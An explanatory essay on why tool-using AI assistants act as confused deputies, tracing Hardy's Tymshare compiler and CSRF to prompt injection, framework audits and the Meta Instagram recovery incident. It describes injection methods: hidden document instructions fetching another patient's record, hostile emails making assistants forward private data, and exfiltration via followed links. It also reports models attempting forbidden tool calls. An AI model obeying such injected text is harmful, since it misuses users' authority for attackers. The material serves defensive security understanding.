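# Why AI Assistants with Broad Permissions Are Confused Deputies, and Why They Are Harder to Bound than Classic Ones

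## What is a confused deputy, and how was the first one fixed?

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of a party that lacks it. The program runs as written, with permissions its owner gave it on purpose, but does damage because someone else picked the target. This requires no break-in or stolen password. Norm Hardy, an operating-system architect, named the problem in 1988 after an accident with a compiler, and security engineers later recognised the same fault in web browsers.

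The term has come back into use for AI assistants, also called agents. These are programs built around a large language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. An assistant can read a person's mail, search company files and send messages through other software, using the permissions of the person or the company. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes the language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". How far the old fixes apply to such a system depends on what went wrong in the old cases and what engineers had available to fix them.

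### Hardy's compiler

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, published in October 1988, describes events from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. He calls the story "nearly true", with inessential details changed.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into something the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Customers could run the compiler and name a file to receive optional debugging output. The staff had also added code that counted which language features people used and wrote the counts to a file called (SYSX)STAT, a name built into the compiler. To let the compiler write there, the staff gave it a "home files license", which allowed a program to write files in its home directory.

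The same directory held (SYSX)BILL, the company's billing information. One customer learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, found the licence for SYSX and opened the file. The debugging output overwrote the billing data. Hardy does not record whether the customer meant any harm, but the diagnosis is the same either way.

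Later retellings tend to simplify this. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, the staff give the compiler write access to the billing file directly, as they do in University of Texas lecture slides also titled *The Confused Deputy*. Miller and colleagues acknowledge the change in a footnote and add that the point is the same. That is true of the logic of the fault, but the simpler version leaves out that nobody at Tymshare decided the compiler should be able to write to BILL. The staff wanted it to write one file, but the system granted permission by directory, and BILL was in the same directory.

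Hardy then has trouble finding anyone to blame. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct at first, and became wrong only when somebody later added the license, although nobody had changed the code. His explanation is that the compiler "serves two masters". The customer who ran it gave it authority to use for the debugging output, and Tymshare gave it the home files license to use for the statistics. When the compiler opened a file, it could not specify which of the two to use, and the operating system accepted any permission that was sufficient.

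Miller and colleagues call this ambient authority, meaning authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where each door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. People who walk through never have to say whom they are acting for. File permissions in Unix operating systems still work this way, as they did in Tymshare's system. A program asks to open a file, and the request succeeds or fails without the program presenting a particular credential.

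### Two repairs that fell short

Having the compiler inspect file names would not have solved the problem, because a name does not show whether the customer has a right to the file. Hardy goes through the possible rules. The compiler could refuse any file outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse anything in SYSX, but the name SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote that code, and somebody with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. Or it could refuse (SYSX)BILL by name. BILL was not the only sensitive file in the directory, though, and the staff would have had to revise the compiler whenever they added another.

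Access control lists, which record who may do what with each file, don't solve the problem either. Hardy leaves the proof as an exercise for the reader. If the system checks every request against the customer's rights alone, the compiler can no longer write its statistics. If the system also accepts the compiler's rights, BILL is exposed again. The right decision depends on who chose the file name, but by the time the request reaches the operating system, it no longer shows this. In *ACLs Don't* (2009), Tyler Close argues more generally that access lists cannot give correct decisions once an interaction involves more than two principals (people, organisations or programs whose authority an action draws on), because the information they need is lost as a request passes from one principal to the next.

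Tymshare added a system call, a request that programs could make to the operating system, to "switch hats". Before opening a file, the compiler could use it to state whether it was acting under its own licence or the customer's authority. A request to open BILL under the customer's authority would then fail, as it should. This fixed the accident and addressed the right problem, because it let the compiler express what its programmers had intended. But some of Tymshare's applications soon needed more than two hats. Programs also held authority over things other than files, which the call did not cover, and Hardy saw no obvious way to generalise it. The changes also spread through the system.

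### Joining the name to the permission

Hardy's preferred solution was to use capabilities. In computer security, a capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and permits its use, so a file's name and the permission to write to it are no longer separate. (This is unrelated to the "capabilities" of an AI model, meaning its skills.) When the staff install the compiler, they give it a capability to the statistics file. A customer who wants debugging output gives it a capability to one of their own files. The compiler uses the first capability to write counts and the second to write debugging output. It handles no file names, and the system doesn't check permissions at the time of writing, because holding a capability is itself permission to write.

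Capabilities prevent this accident. The customer knows the name BILL, but directing the output there requires giving the compiler a capability to write to BILL, which the customer doesn't have. The attempt fails before the compiler does anything.

The Texas slides give a version that works on ordinary Unix machines. A small launcher program with little authority of its own opens the debugging file and passes the compiler a file descriptor, a handle to that one open file. Miller and colleagues consider file descriptors almost the same as capabilities.

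They also caution that removing ambient authority makes it possible to write a deputy that nobody can confuse, but does not guarantee it, since no security model can prevent people from writing bad programs. They imagine a person with a ring of keys who tries every key at each door until one turns. The keys are separate, so the authority is no longer ambient, but the person can still open the wrong door. A program likewise has to keep track of what each permission is for. Capabilities help because each permission arrives with the request it belongs to, which prevents the common kind of attack, in which someone names a resource they have no right to.

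The first confused deputy got a patch, but Hardy and colleagues built the fuller remedy into KeyKOS, a separate operating system in which everything, including directories, ran on capabilities. They had feared that these references would fill its storage. Hardy reports that their capability systems were usually smaller than comparable ones based on access lists, and performed very well. He was a senior architect at Key Logic, the company behind KeyKOS, so he was judging his own product. He had less of a stake in his warning that adding capabilities on top of the traditional mechanisms had hurt some systems more than it helped, because they combined the disadvantages of both.

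Nearly forty years later, people who work on capabilities still complain that others mistake the fault for a bug in the deputy. In Miller's (2026) mailing-list thread *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*, Alan Karp writes, "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else." He rejects the advice that the deputy should check the requester's rights, partly because in many settings it may not be legally allowed to know them (he mentions HIPAA, the American health-privacy law). He also says that least privilege, the rule of giving a component only the permissions its task requires, has nothing to do with the problem.

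That last claim is a little too strong in Hardy's case. A licence limited to STAT would have saved the billing data but left the fault in place. A customer could still have named STAT as the file for debugging output, and the compiler would have overwritten the statistics using a permission it needed and properly held. Hardy makes the same point in a parenthesis, reminding anyone looking for another solution that STAT needs protection too.

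### The same fault in web browsers

In cross-site request forgery, the deputy is a web browser. When a customer logs in to a bank, the bank's site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with each later request, and the bank treats it as proof of who is asking. *Lightweight Server Support for Browser-Based CSRF Protection*, by Czeskis, Moshchuk and colleagues, describes how a hostile page that the customer then visits can make the browser send the bank a transfer request with the cookie attached. A bank that checks only the cookie may then make a transfer that the hostile site chose, because the customer's cookie authorised it. A draft of the cookie standard's security text, circulated as *Seeking feedback on Security Considerations*, explains the cause in Hardy's terms, saying that cookies encourage site operators to separate designation, which is in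 the web address, from authorisation, which is in the cookie.

The usual repair is for the bank to put a secret value in its own pages and require that value with any request that changes something. Browsers do not send the value automatically, so another site's page cannot normally supply it. Developers who add the check by hand can easily miss a place. In late 2012, Czeskis and colleagues found that Google, Amazon, live.com and PayPal all left their logout links without it. Browsers have since begun to withhold cookies from many requests that start on another site. The cause of the fault was well understood by then, but too much of the web relied on these cookies for browsers to withhold them all. *Standardizing Security Semantics of Cross-Site Cookies*, an unfinished draft from the web's standards body, W3C, credits one cookie setting with stopping most forgeries. The strictest setting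 stops more, but it also makes people appear logged out when they follow a link from another site, and few sites use it. The draft recommends that browsers keep sending some cookies with forms submitted from other sites, because online card payments depend on them.

### One request through an AI assistant

An assistant has more parts than a compiler, and a single harmless request passes through all of them. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* uses the example of a user asking about the weather in Paris.

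The developer has written an ordinary program, the runtime, that sits between the user, the model and everything else. The runtime sends the model the user's question and a description of each available tool. A tool is an operation the runtime can carry out, in this case get_weather, and its description covers what it does and what arguments it takes. The model receives all of this as a single stream of text, the context window. According to OpenAI, the tool descriptions go into the system message, the part of the stream that also holds the developer's standing instructions.

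The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that contains the tool's name and the argument value "Paris". The request does nothing in the outside world until the runtime acts on it. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The runtime reads the tool call and contacts the weather service, supplying a password or access key if the service requires one. These passwords and keys are the assistant's credentials, and the model doesn't need to see them. The service returns a temperature of 25 degrees, the runtime adds it to the context window and sends the whole conversation back, and the model writes a sentence for the user. In a longer task, the model may respond with another tool call instead, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or the cycle stops for some other reason. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic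 runs the cycle on its own servers, but the model still only makes requests and the runtime still carries them out.

This loop works the same way when the tool sends email. OpenAI's sample code has a branch for send_email next to the one for get_weather. The model writes the recipient and message text as argument values, and the runtime provides access to the mail account.

Anything a tool returns, such as a temperature, a web page or an email, goes into the same context window as the user's request. This makes prompt injection possible, in which the model treats text from an unauthorised party as an instruction. In direct prompt injection, the assistant's own user enters the text, for example to get past limits the developer has set. In indirect prompt injection, a third party puts the text into something the assistant will read, and never needs to interact with the assistant. The American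 standards agency NIST (2025) attributes the indirect form to language models combining the channel for data with the channel for instructions, and notes that the victim is often the user.

A user who injects text directly into an assistant is in roughly the same position as Tymshare's customer, who ran the compiler directly and used the company's authority through it. Indirect injection is like cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile web page acts through the victim's browser, except that the injected text acts through an assistant.

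### What engineers could rely on

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three ways in which agents differ from the operating-system case. Their decision procedure is probabilistic and depends on the prompt. They receive authority through a chain of people, runtimes, other agents and services. They also receive hostile requests inside documents, emails or tool responses, whereas a classic deputy would have received an explicit call. Each difference corresponds to something Hardy and colleagues could take for granted. Six properties of the compiler helped them limit what it might do, though none was as reliable as it first appears.

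1. Its inputs had a fixed meaning. Whatever a customer typed in the place for the debugging file was the name of a file to write, and nothing else. That told the compiler which file the customer meant. It did not tell the compiler whether the customer had any right to it, and this is where the name checks failed.

2. People could read its code. Hardy could therefore say precisely which change had turned correct code into faulty code. But he could say it only after the loss. To find the fault beforehand, somebody would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file, and Hardy adds that even with those situations identified it was not clear what to do about them.

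3. Its behaviour was repeatable. With the same source code, the same file name and the same permissions, a compiler of this kind does the same thing again. An engineer could reproduce the accident at will, and could test a repair once against that case and trust the result. Cases that nobody had thought to try remained open.

4. It had a fixed purpose. The compiler translated programs, wrote debugging output on request and counted language features, so its owners could set down in advance what kinds of file it had any reason to write. The purpose did grow over time. The counting was a later addition, and the licence came in with it.

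5. It used its authority at identifiable points. To write a file, the compiler had to ask the operating system to open it, which gave engineers one place to put a check, a change of hats or a capability. It was also the place where complexity piled up. Each clause that allowed a new category of access opened holes in programs that had been secure, and each restriction broke programs that had worked. The last time Hardy wrote out the full rule for opening a file, it took fourteen boolean operators, the "and"s and "or"s that join one condition to the next.

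6. It had few sources of authority. There were two, the customer and the home files license, and with only two it was reasonable to think that a program could switch between them. Even at Tymshare the number did not stay at two for long.

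## Why is an LLM-based assistant a confused deputy unless someone prevents it?

An assistant built in the usual way is a confused deputy as soon as it can call a tool, whereas Hardy's compiler became one only after somebody gave it a new licence. The company that runs the assistant supplies the credentials, and a language model picks the action. Unless a developer adds a check, nothing compares that action with the rights of the person who asked for it.

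### The default design

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, describe the usual arrangement, in which the runtime holds one broad credential and passes it unchanged to every tool and to any further agents that join the task. The credential is a token that works for whoever presents it. Whether an action goes ahead depends on the model's own reasoning. They built a small runtime on this pattern and ran four attacks against it, including a hijacked assistant and a stolen token. All four succeeded, though the runtime's design made that nearly certain.

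Before a tool runs, the runtime checks that its name is in a table of tools the developer has registered. It usually also compares the argument values with a schema, which describes the form each value should take, such as a number for an amount or a string of text for an account. If the call passes, the runtime runs the tool with the stored credentials. If an assistant can change the bank account that receives a shop's takings, the schema check will reject a call with no account in it but accept one with an attacker's account number, because that number has the same form as the shop's.

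In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) criticizes developers for confusing two decisions. Tool exposure, which Mellafe Zuvic calls capability gating, determines which tools an assistant may call at all. Per-call authorization determines whether a particular call, with its actual argument values, may go ahead for this person in this session. A runtime that checks only tool exposure treats the model's output as both the request and the permission for it.

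The requester's identity is lost between the request and the tool call. In an ordinary web application, a logged-in customer's request reaches the server with the customer's session, so the server can compare the customer with the record. An assistant's user may also log in, and the application still knows who they are. But the user's sentence then goes into the context window, and the model turns it into a tool call, which has no field for the requester's identity. Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* contrasts this with a direct request from one program to another, which carries the caller's identity. Unless the developer's code reattaches the identity before the tool runs, the tool runs on the assistant's authority alone. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that four parties may be involved by then: the one that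 chose the action, the user who set the task, the runtime that holds the credentials, and the service that receives the request.

The security company Quarkslab built a medical assistant to demonstrate this. Patients logged in to see their records and could ask a chatbot about them. The chatbot used a tool that fetched medical histories by patient number without checking that the number belonged to the logged-in patient, so a patient who asked for somebody else's history received it.

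Quarkslab's testers then told the model, in its standing instructions, to fetch records only for the logged-in patient. The plain request now failed, but an uploaded document with hidden instructions still retrieved the other patient's record. The testers had used a small, older model, so the test is weak evidence about how well current models follow such a rule. Quarkslab then changed the tool to compare the patient number with the session, and the document stopped working even under the original, looser instructions. An even shorter fix removes the patient number from the tool's arguments and takes it from the session, so the model can't choose whose record to fetch.

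### A user who lacks the permission

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, state the condition formally. Let R be the set of permissions in a system, so that (a, b) ∈ R means that a may access or influence b. An authenticated user, one whose identity the system has verified, starts a task, and the assistant takes an action that accesses some target. The assistant is a confused deputy when

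(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R.

In their example, an employee asks the assistant to show all employee salaries. The employee isn't authorized to open the human-resources database, but the assistant is, because it also does administrative work. Both parts of the condition hold, so the assistant is a confused deputy if it runs the query.

If the head of human resources asks the same question, (user, target) is in R and the query is proper. If nobody gave the assistant access to the database, (agent, target) is not in R and the database rejects the query. The user's words and the model's tool call can be identical in each case, so a filter that checks only the words cannot distinguish the proper query from the improper one.

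Taken literally, the condition includes legitimate uses of a deputy's permissions. Hardy's customer had no right to write to the statistics file, but the compiler did, and Tymshare wanted it to record statistics whenever a customer ran it. A support assistant that checks an internal fraud score before paying a refund is in the same position. The billing file was different because the customer had chosen it. Siu and colleagues add the missing requirement that the agent used its own permissions when it should have used the user's. To apply this requirement, a system has to identify on whose behalf each access takes place.

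Their general definition of a secure action includes a test that could do this. It traces each argument of a tool call back to its source and requires that source to have permission to send data to the destination. If the system traces the salary query to the employee, the test fails, as it should. But the assistant also wrote the text of the query, and if the system records the assistant as the source, the test passes and the salaries are leaked. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in a running assistant records which input led to which action, so a defence has to infer it.

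### Text from someone other than the user

This is the narrow meaning of the term, in which a user the system has identified gets something through the assistant that the user is not allowed to have. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies much the same idea between agents, where an agent that lacks a permission asks one that has it, and the second agent accepts the request as legitimate.

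Other researchers also count cases in which a third party's text gets the assistant to misuse the rights of a user who has done nothing wrong. Dantuluri and Sundi define the confused deputy as an agent that injected content steers into using its legitimate authority for an attacker's goal. Mellafe Zuvic defines it the same way, and *Authorization Architectures* treats indirect prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy.

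The choice of meaning determines whether some attacks count as confused deputy problems. Siu and colleagues describe an assistant that summarises customer emails, one of which contains an instruction to send customer data to an outsider. If the employee who asked for the summary may read the data and send email, then (user, target) is in R, and by the narrow condition the assistant is not a confused deputy, even though it has sent the data to an outsider. Siu and colleagues classify this as indirect prompt injection, which they define separately. The instruction must come from a source the system has not authenticated, and the resulting action must fail to serve the user's task. The second condition is needed because a recipe on a website also contains instructions from an unauthenticated source, but a user who asked for help with dinner wants the assistant to follow them.

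Quarkslab's repair shows how the two meanings differ. It compares the request with the session's user, which stops the patient, and a similar check would stop the employee who wants salaries. But that check would let the email's instruction through, because the instruction uses the employee's own rights. A developer who has the narrow meaning in mind can therefore add the right check for one problem and believe it covers both.

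Still, the term "confused deputy" fits the broad meaning. Hardy described a program that used its authority for a party that had none, and the author of a hostile email is such a party. So is the hostile site in cross-site request forgery, which security engineers have long classed as a confused deputy problem.

*Silent Egress*, a 2026 paper on agents that leak data, says that in older cases it was unclear which principal the deputy served, whereas with an assistant it is unclear what the principal intended. This distinction reflects the runtime's records, which list the user as the only principal. The email's author also has intentions, but the runtime has no entry for that person.

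A more serious objection is that prompt injection resembles code injection more than it resembles the Tymshare incident. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) maps it to code and command injection, in which an application fails to screen its input and runs part of it as a program. The resemblance is real, because text that arrives as something to read ends up directing what the program does, much as a hostile web form entry can reach a database as a command in SQL injection. Hardy's case lacks this feature, since the compiler treated the customer's file name only as a file name.

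In the NCSC guidance *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C accepts that the two are similar but thinks it is dangerous to rely on the comparison. Programmers can send a database its commands and data separately, so that it never interprets a customer's entry as a command. Language models have no such separation, so a developer who thinks of SQL injection will expect a fix that does not exist. This is a good reason to avoid the comparison when planning defences, but it doesn't settle which older fault prompt injection resembles, since two faults can have the same cause without being equally fixable.

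The two descriptions are more compatible than the objection suggests because they cover different steps of an attack. Injection lets an outsider's text influence what the model writes. The confused deputy problem lets the model's output do things the outsider could not do alone. Either can occur without the other. Quarkslab's patient first obtained another person's history by asking for it, with no hidden instructions. Injected text can make a model without tools give a false summary, but it can't make it move money. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* itself puts both under one heading, "Instruction Injection and Confused-Deputy Attacks".

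### What the common frameworks check

Most developers build their runtime on a framework, a library of ready-made code for running the loop between model and tools, so the framework's defaults end up in many products. Mellafe Zuvic audited three frameworks: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, which are general-purpose, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects assistants to the payment company Stripe. Mellafe Zuvic read their public source code at fixed versions to see whether each one, by default, checks a tool call's actual argument values against a policy before the tool acts, and refuses the call if the check fails or cannot finish.

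LangChain and LangGraph find the tool by name, usually check the form of the arguments, and run it. Developers can attach functions that observe each call, but these do not reliably block calls. Developers who want a person to approve calls must add that step themselves. LlamaIndex checks that the tool exists and passes it the model's values. If the tool does not exist, LlamaIndex treats this as an ordinary error and sends the model a message, without raising a security alert. Stripe's toolkit has firmer limits, because the developer lists the permitted actions and a restricted key narrows what the credential can do. Within those limits, it forwards whatever amount, currency and customer the model wrote.

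All three, in short, control tool exposure, and none performs per-call authorization by default. To show that this has consequences, Mellafe Zuvic wrote a LangChain tool that changed a merchant's payout account on a simulated system. A fixed tool call containing an attacker's account number stood in for the output of a compromised model. LangChain ran it, and the account changed. (The same call failed when it had to pass through ScopeGate, a policy check that Mellafe Zuvic proposes as the remedy.)

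The audit covers only public code. Mellafe Zuvic tested no live services and reports no specific vulnerability in any product. Stripe also runs a remote server for assistants, which may make further checks not in the public code. The frameworks' documentation leaves the check to the developer, so the finding applies when a developer gives an assistant a tool that can do damage and adds no check. Developers can put the missing check inside each tool, as Quarkslab did.

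The business has to decide who may refund whom, so that policy can't be built into a general-purpose library. But a framework could block a payment tool from running until the developer had supplied a policy, and none of the three frameworks does this.

Dantuluri and Sundi reached the same conclusion about LangGraph roughly two months later by running it. They replaced the model with a script to test only the framework, and calls outside the assistant's task went through. They also inspected the code of two more frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found no built-in limits there either. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting assistants to tools, did somewhat better because its rules tie each access token to one server, which checks the token without involving the model. Dantuluri and Sundi still rate it as open to the confused deputy by default, because a hijacked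 assistant presents a valid token. Both work for VotalAI, which sells the kind of controls they find missing, but anyone can repeat the LangGraph test.

### How often models make such calls

A missing check does harm only if models make calls that it would have stopped. Mellafe Zuvic summarises a companion test of 27 models, run in a sandbox where calls could have no real effects. The injected text presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models attempted the unauthorised call at a mean rate of 0.603, and fifteen flagship models at a mean rate of 0.189.

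These figures count attempts, any of which a runtime check could have stopped, so they don't predict how often attackers will succeed. Individual models also varied widely around the averages. Two of the cheaper models, GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air, made the attempt every time, while the flagship Gemini 3.1 Pro preview never did. Both groups contained models with high rates. There is no confidence interval for the difference between the groups. Mellafe Zuvic formed the cheaper group from models whose cost suits high-volume work, without knowing which models companies use for it.

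A separate comparison gives a reason not to rely on the low scores. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, never attempted the forbidden call when the injected text was a crude request for it, but did so at a rate of 0.571 when the text tied the call to the user's task. The choice of model affects how often the fault appears, but even the flagship models' average rate would be far too high for a payment system with no other check.

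### Meta's account-recovery assistant

In spring 2026, attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts by asking an AI support assistant for password-reset links. Meta, which owns Instagram, had introduced the assistant in March. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts*, the company said at the launch that it was rigorously testing such systems. The assistant could have a reset link emailed to people who were locked out of their accounts. The attackers named somebody else's account and gave their own email address, and the link was sent there. The seized accounts included the Obama White House's dormant account and that of a senior US Space Force official, Krebs on Security (2026) reported on 1 June.

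Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), sent to users on 12 June, dates the episode from 17 April to 31 May. The usual figure for its size comes from Meta's filing with the attorney general of Maine, which *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) reported as "at least 20,225 people". Meta counted accounts that had a password reset through the tool, lacked two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and had probably been entered by an outsider. SecurityWeek noted that some of those logins may have been by the rightful owners, so the figure is better read as a maximum.

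A few days later, Isaac and Tan's *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (2026) cited internal Meta documents that put the number of affected accounts higher, at roughly 34,000. The documents count 20,000 of these as breached, which is consistent with the earlier figure. The title of Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) does not distinguish affected accounts from breached ones. Isaac and Tan do not explain what happened with the other 14,000. Most likely, attackers obtained reset links for them but could not get past two-factor authentication.

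Meta places the fault outside the assistant. Its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, says the "tool itself worked properly and functioned as intended", but a bug in "a separate code path" kept the system from properly verifying that the email address belonged to the account. A Meta spokesman told Isaac and Tan that back-end checks had failed and that "the AI agent itself" was not to blame. The explanation in the notice to users mentions a bug in the recovery system but not AI.

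Meta stands to benefit from this explanation, because it was releasing AI assistants for businesses at about the same time. The internal documents record a decision to pause one experiment, the password chat, and leave every other product running. Meta has published no code or logs that would let an outsider confirm where the check should have been. Still, the explanation is consistent with what others observed and with the promised repair, which takes a few lines of ordinary software to match the email address against the account's existing details before starting any reset.

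We can estimate how much the language model contributed to the failure by imagining a change to one part at a time. If a plain web form replaced the chatbot and the check stayed broken, the form would still send the links. If the check were fixed and the chatbot stayed, no conversation could get a link sent to a stranger's address, even if the model were easy to fool. According to Stack Overflow's article, a more capable model would have handed over the same accounts "with better grammar". A better model might have refused a request about the White House, but it would have had little reason to refuse most requests, since people who really have lost access ask for the same thing.

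The published accounts describe no elaborate persuasion and no text injected by a third party. As far as the public record shows, the model passed on a request it was built to pass on. Ian Goldin, a researcher quoted by Krebs, instead compares chatbots to support staff, who are eager to help and can be tricked. That comparison may hold in general, but it explains little about this case.

Meta's decision to put an assistant in that position also removed the discretion of a support worker, who might have refused when a stranger tried to redirect a celebrity's recovery email. Stack Overflow's article suggests that companies had been relying on this kind of discretion as an unwritten check. It is hard to know how often it worked, since attackers fool human staff too. But when software takes over the job, code has to provide whatever protection that discretion gave, and at Meta the code that should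 have provided it was broken.

In this incident, Meta's system was a confused deputy in the plain sense, because it used Meta's power over accounts for people who had no right to them. The incident fits the formal condition of Siu and colleagues less well, because they assume an authenticated user, and someone locked out of an account cannot log in. The fix sketched in Stack Overflow's article has the same problem. It refuses any session that has not authenticated as the account's owner, which in account recovery would turn away nearly everyone who needs help. Meta's planned check works without a login, because the link goes only to an address already on file. It does not help people who have also lost access to that address, who need some other proof of ownership from outside the conversation.

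## What do broad permissions add to the danger?

The damage at Meta came from one permission, sending password-reset links, and many assistants have more. If a web page contains hidden instructions, an assistant that can only look up the weather may give a wrong forecast. An assistant with access to email and a payment account may send its owner's emails and money to a stranger. The model can make the same mistake in both cases. Permissions determine how much harm a misread instruction can do, but they don't affect how often the model misreads one.

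The number of people who can try to cause that outcome depends on what the assistant reads. If it reads only its owner's notes, strangers can't try, however much the assistant can do. If it reads incoming mail, anyone who knows the address can try, and if it searches the web, so can anyone who can publish a page. *How are AI agents used* (Stein, 2026), a study for the UK's AI Security Institute, also separates what an agent reads from what it can do. An agent is more likely to encounter hostile instructions when it browses the open web, and it can carry them out only if it has tools for taking actions.

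### Excessive agency

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security faults, calls too much power of this kind "excessive agency". OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* (2025) defines it as the weakness that lets a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output cause damage, whatever made the model go wrong, so it covers mistakes as well as attacks. OWASP attributes it to too much functionality, too many permissions or too much autonomy.

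Excessive functionality means that a tool can do things the job doesn't require. A developer who wants an assistant to read documents may pick a ready-made extension that can also edit and delete them. Excessive permissions mean that the account a tool uses has more access than the tool needs. A tool that only reads from a database may connect with an account that can also change and delete records, or a tool for fetching one user's files may use an account that can open everybody's. Excessive autonomy means that the assistant takes serious actions, such as deleting a user's documents, without anyone confirming them.

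OWASP's main example is a personal assistant that summarises incoming email. It only needs to read messages, but the developer has chosen an extension that can also send them. A hostile email then gets the model to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The developer has three possible repairs, one for each cause, which are to use an extension with no send function, give the assistant a read-only credential, or require the user to approve each message before it goes out. Limiting how fast the assistant can send mail would reduce the damage without preventing it.

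A read-only credential gives more protection than leaving out the send function, because the mail service enforces the read-only limit even if the extension has a bug or somebody steals the credential.

OWASP measures excess against what the job requires, so a developer can remove every unnecessary permission and still have an assistant that a stranger can turn against its user. Suppose the user wants the assistant to answer mail as well as summarise it. It then needs the send function and permission to send, so neither is excessive, but the hostile email works as before. Of the three repairs, only requiring the user's approval remains.

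### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. The warning applies whether or not the assistant needs each permission. An assistant with all three can receive an attacker's instruction, collect the private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this, because the attacker then has no data to steal, no way to get instructions to the model or no way to get the data out.

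Willison reports that vendors have usually responded to such attacks by blocking the routes by which data can leave. The ability to send data out is the easiest element to give up, since people often want an assistant so that it can read private data and outside content. But the routes are hard to list in full. Data can leave through any tool that makes web requests, an image that loads from an outside address, or a link that the user clicks.

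A careful restriction can still leave a gap, as Anthropic found with its Claude chatbot. Claude's page-fetching tool could open only web addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned, which stopped an attacker from having Claude put private data into a new address and open it. In July 2026, Willison described a gap that Ayush Paul had found (*30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*). The tool also followed links on pages it had already fetched, and Paul used those links to obtain a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic removed the tool's ability to follow them.

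Lists of approved destinations have a related weakness. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, could contact only certain domains, but one of them was Anthropic's service for developers, where an attacker can also hold an account. The security firm PromptArmor showed that files could be sent to an attacker's account there. The list was too broad, like Tymshare's licence for a whole directory, because it approved the domain without limiting whose account could receive the files.

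In June 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which limits outgoing network requests. OpenAI says injected text can still affect ChatGPT's answers, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, says the mode makes ChatGPT somewhat less useful and is meant for people at higher risk. Willison approves of it because it blocks requests with fixed rules rather than a model that could be fooled. He also infers that ChatGPT's ordinary settings do not reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data.

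None of this protects against unwanted deletions or payments. Theft requires information to travel back to the attacker, but to delete files an attacker only has to get an instruction to an assistant that has a tool for deleting them. *Google’s Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) accordingly lists rogue actions and the disclosure of sensitive data as separate risks.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) tries to cover both. It widens the third element from sending data out to the ability to "change state or communicate externally", and expands the private data element to include sensitive systems. Meta advises that an agent should have no more than two of the three properties in one session until developers can reliably detect prompt injection. If it needs all three, a person or some other reliable check should supervise it.

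Meta's example is an email assistant. The developer can let it read mail only from trusted senders, run it where it has no sensitive data, or let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has read the draft. By this standard, Meta's own account-recovery assistant, which appeared some months later, had all three properties and relied on the check that turned out to be broken.

Willison at first welcomed the rule for filling the gap in the trifecta. He then updated *New prompt injection papers* (2025) with the objection that untrusted input combined with the power to change things can do harm even when the agent has no access to anything private. Whether he is right depends on what counts as a sensitive system. If the term covers any system where an unwanted change would hurt somebody, an agent without access to such systems can do little harm, and the rule holds almost by definition.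 If it covers only confidential systems, it leaves out a public encyclopedia, and a hostile web page could still lead an agent to erase the encyclopedia's articles. Meta itself presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and says it does not cover an agent's own mistakes.

### Counting the paths

In an invented example, an office assistant reads the inbox, shared documents and the web, three sources that outsiders can write to. It has eight tools that change or send something: send mail, delete mail, edit files, delete files, share files, post in a chat, book meetings and pay suppliers. An instruction in any source could call for any tool, so there are 3 × 8 = 24 paths from a source to an action.

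Disconnecting the web leaves 2 × 8 = 16 paths, while keeping it and adding a ninth tool gives 3 × 9 = 27. Each source has a path to every tool, so with three sources and eight tools, removing a source eliminates eight paths and removing a tool eliminates three. If a ninth tool is added, everyone who can write to any of the three sources can try to use it.

The count leaves out most of what a risk estimate would need. It gives a path from the web to a payment the same weight as a path from a shared document to a meeting. The web, where almost anyone can publish, counts as one source, and so does a folder that ten suppliers can edit. A tool that runs any command on a computer also counts once, although it can do the work of the other eight. Tools that only read don't count, even though an attacker who wants data depends on them. A path still counts even if a working authorization check blocks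 it.

The count also misses longer routes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that the same service, such as an inbox, can be both a target of the assistant's actions and a source of untrusted text. If the assistant copies a hostile passage into a shared document, it may read that passage again during another task. The count is useful for comparing two versions of one assistant, but it is weak evidence of whether either is safe.

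### The Copilot and Claude Code leaks

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, examine eleven real attacks on assistants and identify the security principles that failed in each. Two of the attacks leaked data that the user was entitled to read.

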